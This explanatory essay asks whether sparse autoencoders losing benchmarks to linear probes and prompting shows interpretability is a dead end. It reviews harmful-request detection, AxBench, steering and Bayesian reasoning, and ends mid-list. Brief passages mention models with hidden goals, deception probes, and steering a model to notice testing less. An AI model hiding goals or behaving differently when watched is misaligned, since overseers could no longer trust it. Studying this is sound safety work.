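# Does losing near-term benchmarks show that interpretability research is a dead end, or only that the science is young?

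## What is being judged, and what does losing a test mean?

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a modern network performs well, but they do not write the rules it follows, and usually nobody knows how it works. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. The goals they list include spotting dangerous reasoning in AI systems and predicting how a system will act in new situations.

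In 2025, several of the best-known interpretability methods lost to much simpler ones on practical tasks. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned away from its old aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Some researchers think the field is at a dead end, while others think the tests came too soon.

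### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, then applies a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for a given input, which researchers treat as a vector, a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

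A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a picture or the presence of Arabic script in a text. Some neurons, but not all, represent a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

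The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets separately, so its responses aren't explained by a hidden resemblance between cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Polysemantic neurons are also common in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

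Why would training mix cats with cars? Olah and colleagues found a clue in the wiring. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. (Cammarata has since argued that the field, himself included, misread this evidence, as *I Can See Everything* recounts.)

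*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this overlap can work. A tiny network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it kept more, up to all five, each with its own direction in the plane, pointing to a corner of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a false signal, called interference, of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU with a small negative offset can filter this out, and rare features seldom occur together, so the false signals seldom add up. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions almost at right angles to one another, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller.

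Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, but there are others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the error, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

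### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not neurons, researchers need some way of finding the directions. Bricken and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features. For an activation vector x the approximation is

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. The SAE computes each fᵢ(x) from x with a weighted sum and a ReLU. In training it minimises

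‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and the constant λ sets its weight.

The penalty can favor a slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses fewer features. For example, let x = (1.2, 1.7), b = 0 and λ = 0.2, and let two of the available directions be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reproduce x exactly with strengths of 2.0625 and 0.0625, for a loss of 0.2 × 2.125 = 0.425. Using only the first direction, with strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6). This adds a squared error of 0.01 but reduces the penalty to 0.4, so the total loss is lower, at 0.41. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so a person (or another AI model) has to look at the inputs that activate each one and name it.

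Bricken and colleagues applied this to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one set of 4,096 closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the feature was active. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, so the feature affected the model's predictions. No single neuron did the same job. The result was impressive, and many teams adopted the method. But Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some deep sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

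### Probes and steering vectors

Two older and simpler tools also work on activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for outsiders on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example with three neurons. A researcher collects a model's activations as it processes texts about cats and averages them to get a "cat" direction, (0.8, 0, 0.35). To classify a new activation vector, say (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the researcher multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results: 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70. For (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the sum is 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.4, the probe labels the first text as about cats and the second as not. In practice, the probe learns its weights and cut-off from examples of both kinds.

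Researchers using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, and a successful probe doesn't prove that the layer it reads already detects that thing. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, notes that an image model detects snouts, fur and eyes in the layers just before it detects dog heads. A probe on one of those earlier layers will predict dog heads very well, and a careless researcher will report a dog-head detector in a layer that doesn't have one.

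A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can compute one from just two prompts that differ in the relevant respect. If the prompts produce activations of (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), the difference is (0.5, 0, 0.4). Subtracting it from a later activation of (0.7, 0.3, 0.6) leaves (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), and the model continues from those values. Anthropic's researchers used a vector from a single pair of prompts to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better at this, although its team would have expected them to help.

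### What counts as a loss

A downstream task is a practical job, such as detecting harmful requests, that researchers can use to score a method. A baseline is the simple or standard method that a new method has to beat. For detecting harmful requests, the baseline might be a linear probe or prompting a language model to classify the request. A method loses when a simpler one scores at least as well on the same task with the same data. A tie counts as a loss because the more elaborate method takes more resources to build and run.

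Suppose a detector built on SAE features catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and a linear probe catches 92, with the same number of false alarms. The SAE loses the comparison, but its features clearly carry information about harmful requests. The score also leaves out anything an SAE can do that a probe cannot, such as finding a feature that nobody had thought to label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

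What a loss means also depends on which method wins. Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability into two approaches. Reverse engineering starts from the parts of a network and tries to determine what each does, while concept-based interpretability starts from a human concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. SAEs belong to the first approach and probes to the second, so when a probe beats an SAE, one interpretability method has beaten another. Losing to plain prompting, which doesn't use the network's internals at all, would be worse news for the field as a whole.

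Many of the things that safety researchers care about do not exist yet, so they use proxy tasks, which can be measured today and stand in for goals that nobody can test directly. One of Google DeepMind's examples is a proxy for finding the hidden goals of future AI systems. Researchers train a present-day model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to find it. Such an exercise can be worthwhile even if the result has no practical use. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that if an insight lets someone solve a problem that nobody else can, even a toy problem, this is evidence that the insight is real.

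An intrinsic test, by contrast, checks whether an explanation matches the network, rather than whether it is useful in practice. The obvious test for an SAE measures how closely it reconstructs the activations with a given number of active features. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes a stricter one in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers write down an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs.

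Intrinsic tests also have problems. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The weaker ones are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and relied on several rough signs instead, including whether the features made sense to a person. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and saw the reconstruction error fall, but was unsure what a lower error still well above zero implies about the network.

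### Two aims

Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely or almost completely. Gao defends it by comparing it to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at every step, rather than printing out a few values to find a bug. Using a debugger often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they had. Gao also expects deep understanding to carry over better to future AI systems that differ from today's. A commenter on his post objected that the goal is unreachable because a network absorbs more detail about the world than any human can hold in mind. Gao acknowledges that the goal might not be achievable.

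Pragmatic interpretability means working on concrete safety problems with whatever method succeeds, and measuring progress by results on tasks. Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with prompting, probes and steering, and trying something more complicated only when these have failed. The team does not ask for ambitious work to stop, but wants it judged by results on tasks too. Gao disagrees, because he thinks steadily stricter intrinsic tests give ambitious research all the feedback it needs for now. A method that loses on a well-chosen task has failed at that task by the pragmatic standard, while for Gao the loss matters only to the extent that the task depends on understanding the network.

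### Two readings of a loss

On one reading, the approach does not work. If SAEs recovered the units in which a network really computes, a detector that uses those units ought to beat one that never looked for them, above all on out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the data on which it was trained. Google DeepMind's team predicted exactly this and found that the prediction mostly failed. The methods had years of effort behind them, and their opponents were cheap. Perhaps, then, the units are not real, or they are real and knowing them does not help, and in either case more of the same looks like a poor investment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had doubted the approach for years, commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". There is a broader version of the complaint, which Christopher Potts of Stanford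 sets out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* in order to reject it: AI has made astounding progress, and interpretability has had no prominent part in it. (Potts replies with cases where it did help, among them a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that led to a better classifier.)

On the other reading, the science is too young for this test. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability had no agreement on what to study, by what methods, or how to judge the results. Tools from such a field are first attempts, while linear classifiers draw on many decades of statistics, so it is no surprise if the classifiers win wherever someone can supply good labels. In his 2023 essay, Olah presents the work on superposition as a foundation on which researchers might one day rest claims about whole networks, including what a model will never do, and he acknowledges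 that the plan may well fail. Until that work is further along, it is of little use to anyone who needs a harmful-request detector this year. Richard Ngo, another commenter on the DeepMind post, went further and argued that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand what the most important breakthroughs will be good for.

Losses on near-term benchmarks may count against the attempt to explain neural networks from the inside, or only against expecting useful results from it so soon. The scores alone cannot show which, because a method with no future and a method at an early stage would both lose to a linear probe today.

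## Which tests did interpretability methods lose, and by how much?

### Harmful requests in disguise

The linear probe's best-known win dates from March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published research notes testing whether SAEs were useful in practice. They chose a task they thought would suit SAEs, which was detecting harmful user requests from a chat model's activations. The model was Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had trained on the Gemma 2 models.

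The team expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar inputs, because a probe limited to a few readable features should rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence. A linear probe can also use directions that separate the training examples only by chance.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to drop its safeguards, for instance through an instruction to play a character. Other prompts combined harmful text with an innocent request about it, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training set.

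The score, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted it would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

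Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations x. Its score was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order when it used the reconstructions, compared with about one in a thousand when it used the real activations.

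Two things may have tilted this test against SAEs. The baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best tie it. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data before the comparison. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. If the team hadn't removed accidental differences like this, the linear probe would presumably have relied on them too and done worse on new prompts.

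Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few features, since what counts as harmful depends partly on who labels the data. If so, even a perfect SAE could lose. Smith and colleagues said they had become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win on unfamiliar inputs.

### A hundred more datasets

A loss on one task could be due to chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. The two projects were not independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with other SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

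Each SAE probe was a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other common classifiers. The SAE probes and the baselines used the same labels.

The "quiver of arrows" design tests whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data (examples held back from training) and is scored on how that method does on fresh test data. Adding a method can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data by luck and 0.88 on the test data. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02.

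With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since the baselines do well in easy conditions, so they also tested harder ones. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and changed the inputs between training and testing. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner would have picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but with no average gain. With flipped labels or changed inputs, the validation data can't be trusted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

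In one failure, an SAE feature scored 0.99 at detecting whether a text contained the phrase "living room", and its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature had seemed to represent living rooms, but it was not active at all on the French phrase.

### Gains that did not last

In some places SAEs did look better at first. In 2024 Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Its researchers had taken each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation, the share of tasks on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline was still reading only the last token. They therefore built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. For token activations x₁, x₂, … it computes

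score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with weights wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Training sets both vectors, v to measure how strongly each token indicates the concept and q to determine how much each token counts. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Ordinary logistic regression could also find the kinds of problems in datasets that SAEs had revealed. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled "grammatical". The feature was often right, and a vote by three large language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression flagged such sentences too. In another dataset, a punctuation feature showed that the AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers could also find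 this pattern with logistic regression, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

These two cases are less damaging to SAEs than the pooling result, because the researchers used SAEs to find both problems and only then looked for a simpler method. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

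Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that the method only needs time, though fourteen months is not long.

Kantamneni and colleagues read all activations from layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. If the model represents a concept in a few features at another layer, the SAE probe misses it, while a baseline can still get the answer by combining many weak signals. The researchers also acknowledge that even the model's true features, if they exist, might help only a little with this kind of task.

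### AxBench

Both of those tests involved reading a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering. One of its authors, Christopher Potts, has defended interpretability research against its sceptics. The paper used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, and a language model had written half of them to include the concept.

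In the detection test, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. Some of the test texts are traps that use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary request while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

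score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a model that writes only "bridge bridge bridge" gets zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC, 0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
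| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, had the best detection score, 0.247 above the SAE. It works like a steering vector made from a pair of prompts, but it subtracts the model's average activations on many texts without the concept from its average on many texts with it.

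Most of that gap comes from the baseline's access to labelled examples. The SAE had none in this comparison and relied on a feature whose automatic description named the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the gap shrank to 0.025. The baseline's use of labels still seems fair, because the examples for one concept cost less than a cent to generate. The test was also rather easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so high scores here don't show that a method has found anything deep.

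In steering, the labelled examples did not help the SAE. The linear probe, almost perfect at detection, steered worse than the SAE, so the benchmark's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, is true of only some simple baselines. The more serious loss was to prompting. Simply asking the model to mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, worked far better than changing its activations, and beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half.

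Prompting has an advantage here because the developers trained these models to do what a prompt asks. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and those descriptions are often poor. If a description is wrong, the feature fails the test even if it steers the model well towards something else. Wu and colleagues accept that bad descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

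### Better features, better steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) soon followed this up in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointing out that a feature can respond to a concept in the input without having much effect on the output. One feature in Gemma 2 was strongly active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing a phrase about primary schools. A feature in a later layer promoted the word "hair", and at a moderate strength it led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

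To find features of the useful kind, they take the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most directly, turn the feature up on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, r is its rank among all the model's possible next tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. High scores occur mostly in later layers, and few features both respond strongly to a word and promote it.

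On AxBench, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B then scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. The filter explains only part of this roughly threefold improvement. Without it, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different requests and a different judge model. The filter also removes the concepts on which SAEs do worst, while the baseline scores, copied from AxBench, cover all concepts. Prompting still scored far higher, at 1.075 and 1.072.

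Other ways of choosing features have since done better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ranked features by how much they change the model's confidence about its next token, and this beat the output score in all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) starts from the fact that SAEs often split one concept across several features. It found that taking only the features with the best statistical scores was suboptimal, and that adding features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe can help.

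The most favourable re-run for SAEs so far appeared in May 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic feature descriptions with tags from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They call a feature a baseball feature, for example, if it is active on posts tagged "baseball" and seldom on others. They kept the 50 best matches on each of eleven forums and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering matched AxBench's figure for LoRA, about 0.6. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that much of the original problem came from the labels.

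Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal of AxBench, which seems right. But they took the LoRA figure from AxBench, which used different and often stranger concepts, while their own method selects common topics for which the SAE has a good feature. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still won. They argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison because models are trained to follow prompts, and they don't recommend SAE steering for products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, interesting mainly as a way to check whether a feature means what researchers think it means.

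SAEs look worse on CLaS-Bench (2026), which tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. In their survey of 138 SAE studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the raw activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. They warn that the two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. For late 2026, they advise trying a direction in the raw activations before using an SAE.

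### Personal information in chat messages

SAEs have also won a few comparisons, and one win led to a product. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, but privacy concerns ruled out training a detector on real messages. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nguyen, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on artificial messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model.

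The SAE probes, which Rakuten put into use, found more of the personal information than any other probe, including the kind that weighs every token in the prompt. They also lost less accuracy when moved from artificial to real messages. Google DeepMind's team had hoped to see this in its own tests but didn't. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal information gave an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 51%, while the SAE probe on the same model reached 96%. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but at 10 to 500 times the cost.

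In this test, reading a model's internals with SAE probes clearly beat prompting the same model, but by the definition used so far, the probes lost to fine-tuning. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the job, matched the probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire responds that once an SAE is running, a company can add more detectors at almost no cost, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new job.

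Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs beat other probes here and not elsewhere: the move from artificial to real data may have been a larger change than in earlier tests, and their SAE was smaller relative to its model, with less splitting of concepts. The detectors also had to judge every token rather than the whole prompt. Language seems to matter too, since the SAE probes did not beat the others on English data alone. Goodfire had trained its SAE partly on Japanese web text, which the other probes never had, and this may have helped.

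Smith and colleagues found most of the other wins niche. In one from 2024, SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from using regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a mixed record because they are suited to discovering unknown concepts, while the tests they lost involved known ones. In those tests, someone had already named a concept and wanted to detect it or add it to a model's output. SAEs are an odd choice for either task, since an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the activations it came from, and prompting can already add a concept. Linear probes, however, need labels, so they can't be used to discover a concept that no one has identified.

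To learn what makes people click on news headlines, a researcher can train an SAE on headlines and have a language model describe each feature by comparing headlines that activate it with headlines that don't. Features found this way include "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Direct requests or demands". The researcher can then check which features predict clicks. The same approach found concepts that predict the party of a speaker in Congress. Anthropic's researchers have used closely related methods to find out what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

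The argument fits the evidence fairly well. Even the teams that reported losses found SAEs useful for noticing things they weren't looking for, such as the question marks in the harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. But discovery has no agreed score like AUROC, and SAEs have been compared with far fewer strong baselines on it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could make their own discoveries with other methods once they tried. For the headlines, an obvious baseline would be a language model that reads them and suggests what draws clicks.

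The table below sets out the main comparisons.

| Task | Winner | Margin | What may have tilted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks (Smith and colleagues) | Linear probe | 0.999; about 0.05 less for a probe on SAE reconstructions | Baseline at the ceiling; data cleaned with the help of SAEs |
| 113 classification tasks (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Standard classifiers | No average gain from adding SAE probes; SAE win rate of 8.7% against whole-prompt baselines | A layer chosen because baselines did best there |
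| Detecting concepts (Wu and colleagues) | Difference in means | 0.942 to 0.695, or to 0.917 if the SAE gets labels | Labels for the baseline only |
| Steering (Wu and colleagues) | Prompting | 0.894 to 0.165 | Models trained to follow prompts; poor feature descriptions |
| Steering with filtered features (Arad and colleagues) | Prompting | 1.075 to 0.546 at layer 20; 1.072 to 0.470 at layer 31 | Weak features removed, in favour of SAEs |
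| Steering with features named after tags (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Prompting | SAEs behind prompting, but level with LoRA (about 0.6) on several forums | Common topics, in favour of SAEs; LoRA figure from other concepts |
| Choosing the output language (CLaS-Bench, in Lamsiyah and colleagues) | Difference in means on raw activations | 84.5 to 42.3 | Different layers |
| Personal information in real messages (Goodfire) | Fine-tuned DeBERTa; SAE the best of the probes | Tie on exact matches, DeBERTa ahead on partial ones | Japanese text in the SAE's training, in favour of SAEs |
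| Finding unnamed concepts (Peng and colleagues) | SAEs, on the cases so far | No common score | Few strong baselines, in favour of SAEs |

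## When does a lost test count against a research programme?

A lost test is evidence of a dead end only to the extent that a dead end makes the loss more likely than immaturity does. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(loss | dead end) / P(loss | immature)

Here P(loss | dead end) is the chance of losing if the approach will never work, and P(loss | immature) is the chance of losing if it will eventually work but is still at an early stage. If the two are nearly equal, even an embarrassing loss is little evidence for either explanation.

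### What one loss is worth

Suppose someone thinks a method is equally likely to be a dead end or merely immature. Suppose also that a dead-end method loses 95% of its practical tests and wins the rest by luck, while an immature method loses 80%, because its tools are first attempts and the baselines are old and good. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. One loss multiplies the odds of a dead end by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 50% to 54%. Five independent losses multiply the odds by 2.36 and raise the probability to 70%.

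A single loss can count as much if it comes on a task the programme's researchers expected to win. If an immature method would lose that task only 40% of the time, the loss multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.4, about 2.38, and the probability again reaches 70%.

With the same numbers, an ordinary win is much stronger evidence than an ordinary loss. A dead-end method wins 5% of the time and an immature one 20%, so one win divides the odds of a dead end by four, which lowers its probability from 50% to 20%. It would then take about eight ordinary losses to bring the probability back to 50%. This holds only for wins over strong baselines, since even a dead-end method can often beat a weak one. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had worked just as hard on the baseline.

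Smith and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about their own results. They did not think any single loss was strong evidence, because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs. They worried more about the shortage of wins, arguing that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing task on which SAEs beat the baselines.

### When losses share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, one loss does not make the next more likely. Tests that rely on the same SAEs don't meet this condition. Suppose the approach is merely immature and every test uses the same public collection of SAEs, which has a 60% chance of being too crude to win any test and a 40% chance of being decent, with an even chance of losing each test. The chance of losing any one test is still 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the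 chance of losing all five is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5⁵, about 0.61, whereas with independent tests it would be 0.8⁵, about 0.33. If a dead-end method's losses are still independent, it loses all five with probability 0.95⁵, about 0.77. Five losses then raise the probability of a dead end to only 56%, slightly higher than after one loss.

The real tests overlap a good deal. The studies by Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. share two authors and a collection of SAEs, and both read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The 113 classification tasks all used the same few SAEs, so they are much closer to one independent test than to 113, although the repeat on Llama 3.1 8B adds some evidence. AxBench also used Gemma 2 models, but it added steering, a different use of the features.

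Other teams also reported losses. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons, and found that SAE features did this less well than the baselines. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Smith and colleagues called their own probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to make them change direction. They changed direction because other teams had found similar results in probing, unlearning and steering. That seems a reasonable way to treat partly independent evidence.

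### A prediction that failed

Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests is the closest real case to a loss where the research programme should have had an advantage. The team expected linear probes to win on familiar prompts, where training on labels gives them an obvious advantage, so that win was weak evidence against the programme. But the team expected probes built on a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, and linear probes won there too. With the illustrative figure of 0.4, this one result would move even odds to a 70% chance that the programme is a dead end.

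Afterwards, the team became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. If an immature method really had a 0.6 chance of losing, the loss raises the probability of a dead end only from 50% to 61%. This kind of revision needs scrutiny, because anyone can find reasons after a loss why it was likely all along. It is more credible when the reasons would have applied whatever the result.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave some reasons of that kind for the 113 tasks. An SAE that found every feature in a layer and reconstructed the activations perfectly might still lose, because the model may not represent the relevant property as a direction. For example, Gemma 2 may have no direction for whether one sentence logically follows from another. Or the property may be a combination of many features, while the probe can use only a few. A baseline can still do fairly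 well by adding up many weak clues. If a perfect SAE would lose a test, losing it is almost no evidence about whether SAEs can be perfected. Someone replying in the same thread accepted this for anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but still counted the results against SAEs, because SAEs that capture the model's own concepts and miss the ones people care about would be much less useful in practice.

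For the harmful requests, these reasons explain only part of the loss. About 20 features were enough to classify the familiar prompts almost perfectly, so the limit on the number of features was not the problem there. Smith and colleagues' probe on the full reconstruction could use every feature but still did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. A perfect reconstruction would have given both probes the same input and left no gap between them, so this gap came from the quality of these particular SAEs. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap only from 0.048 to 0.039.

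Smith and colleagues list several things that may have gone wrong, and they point in different directions:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of features, which could be a basic problem for SAEs, because people want to detect things like it. (If vague labels are to blame, it is odd that linear probes did so well.)
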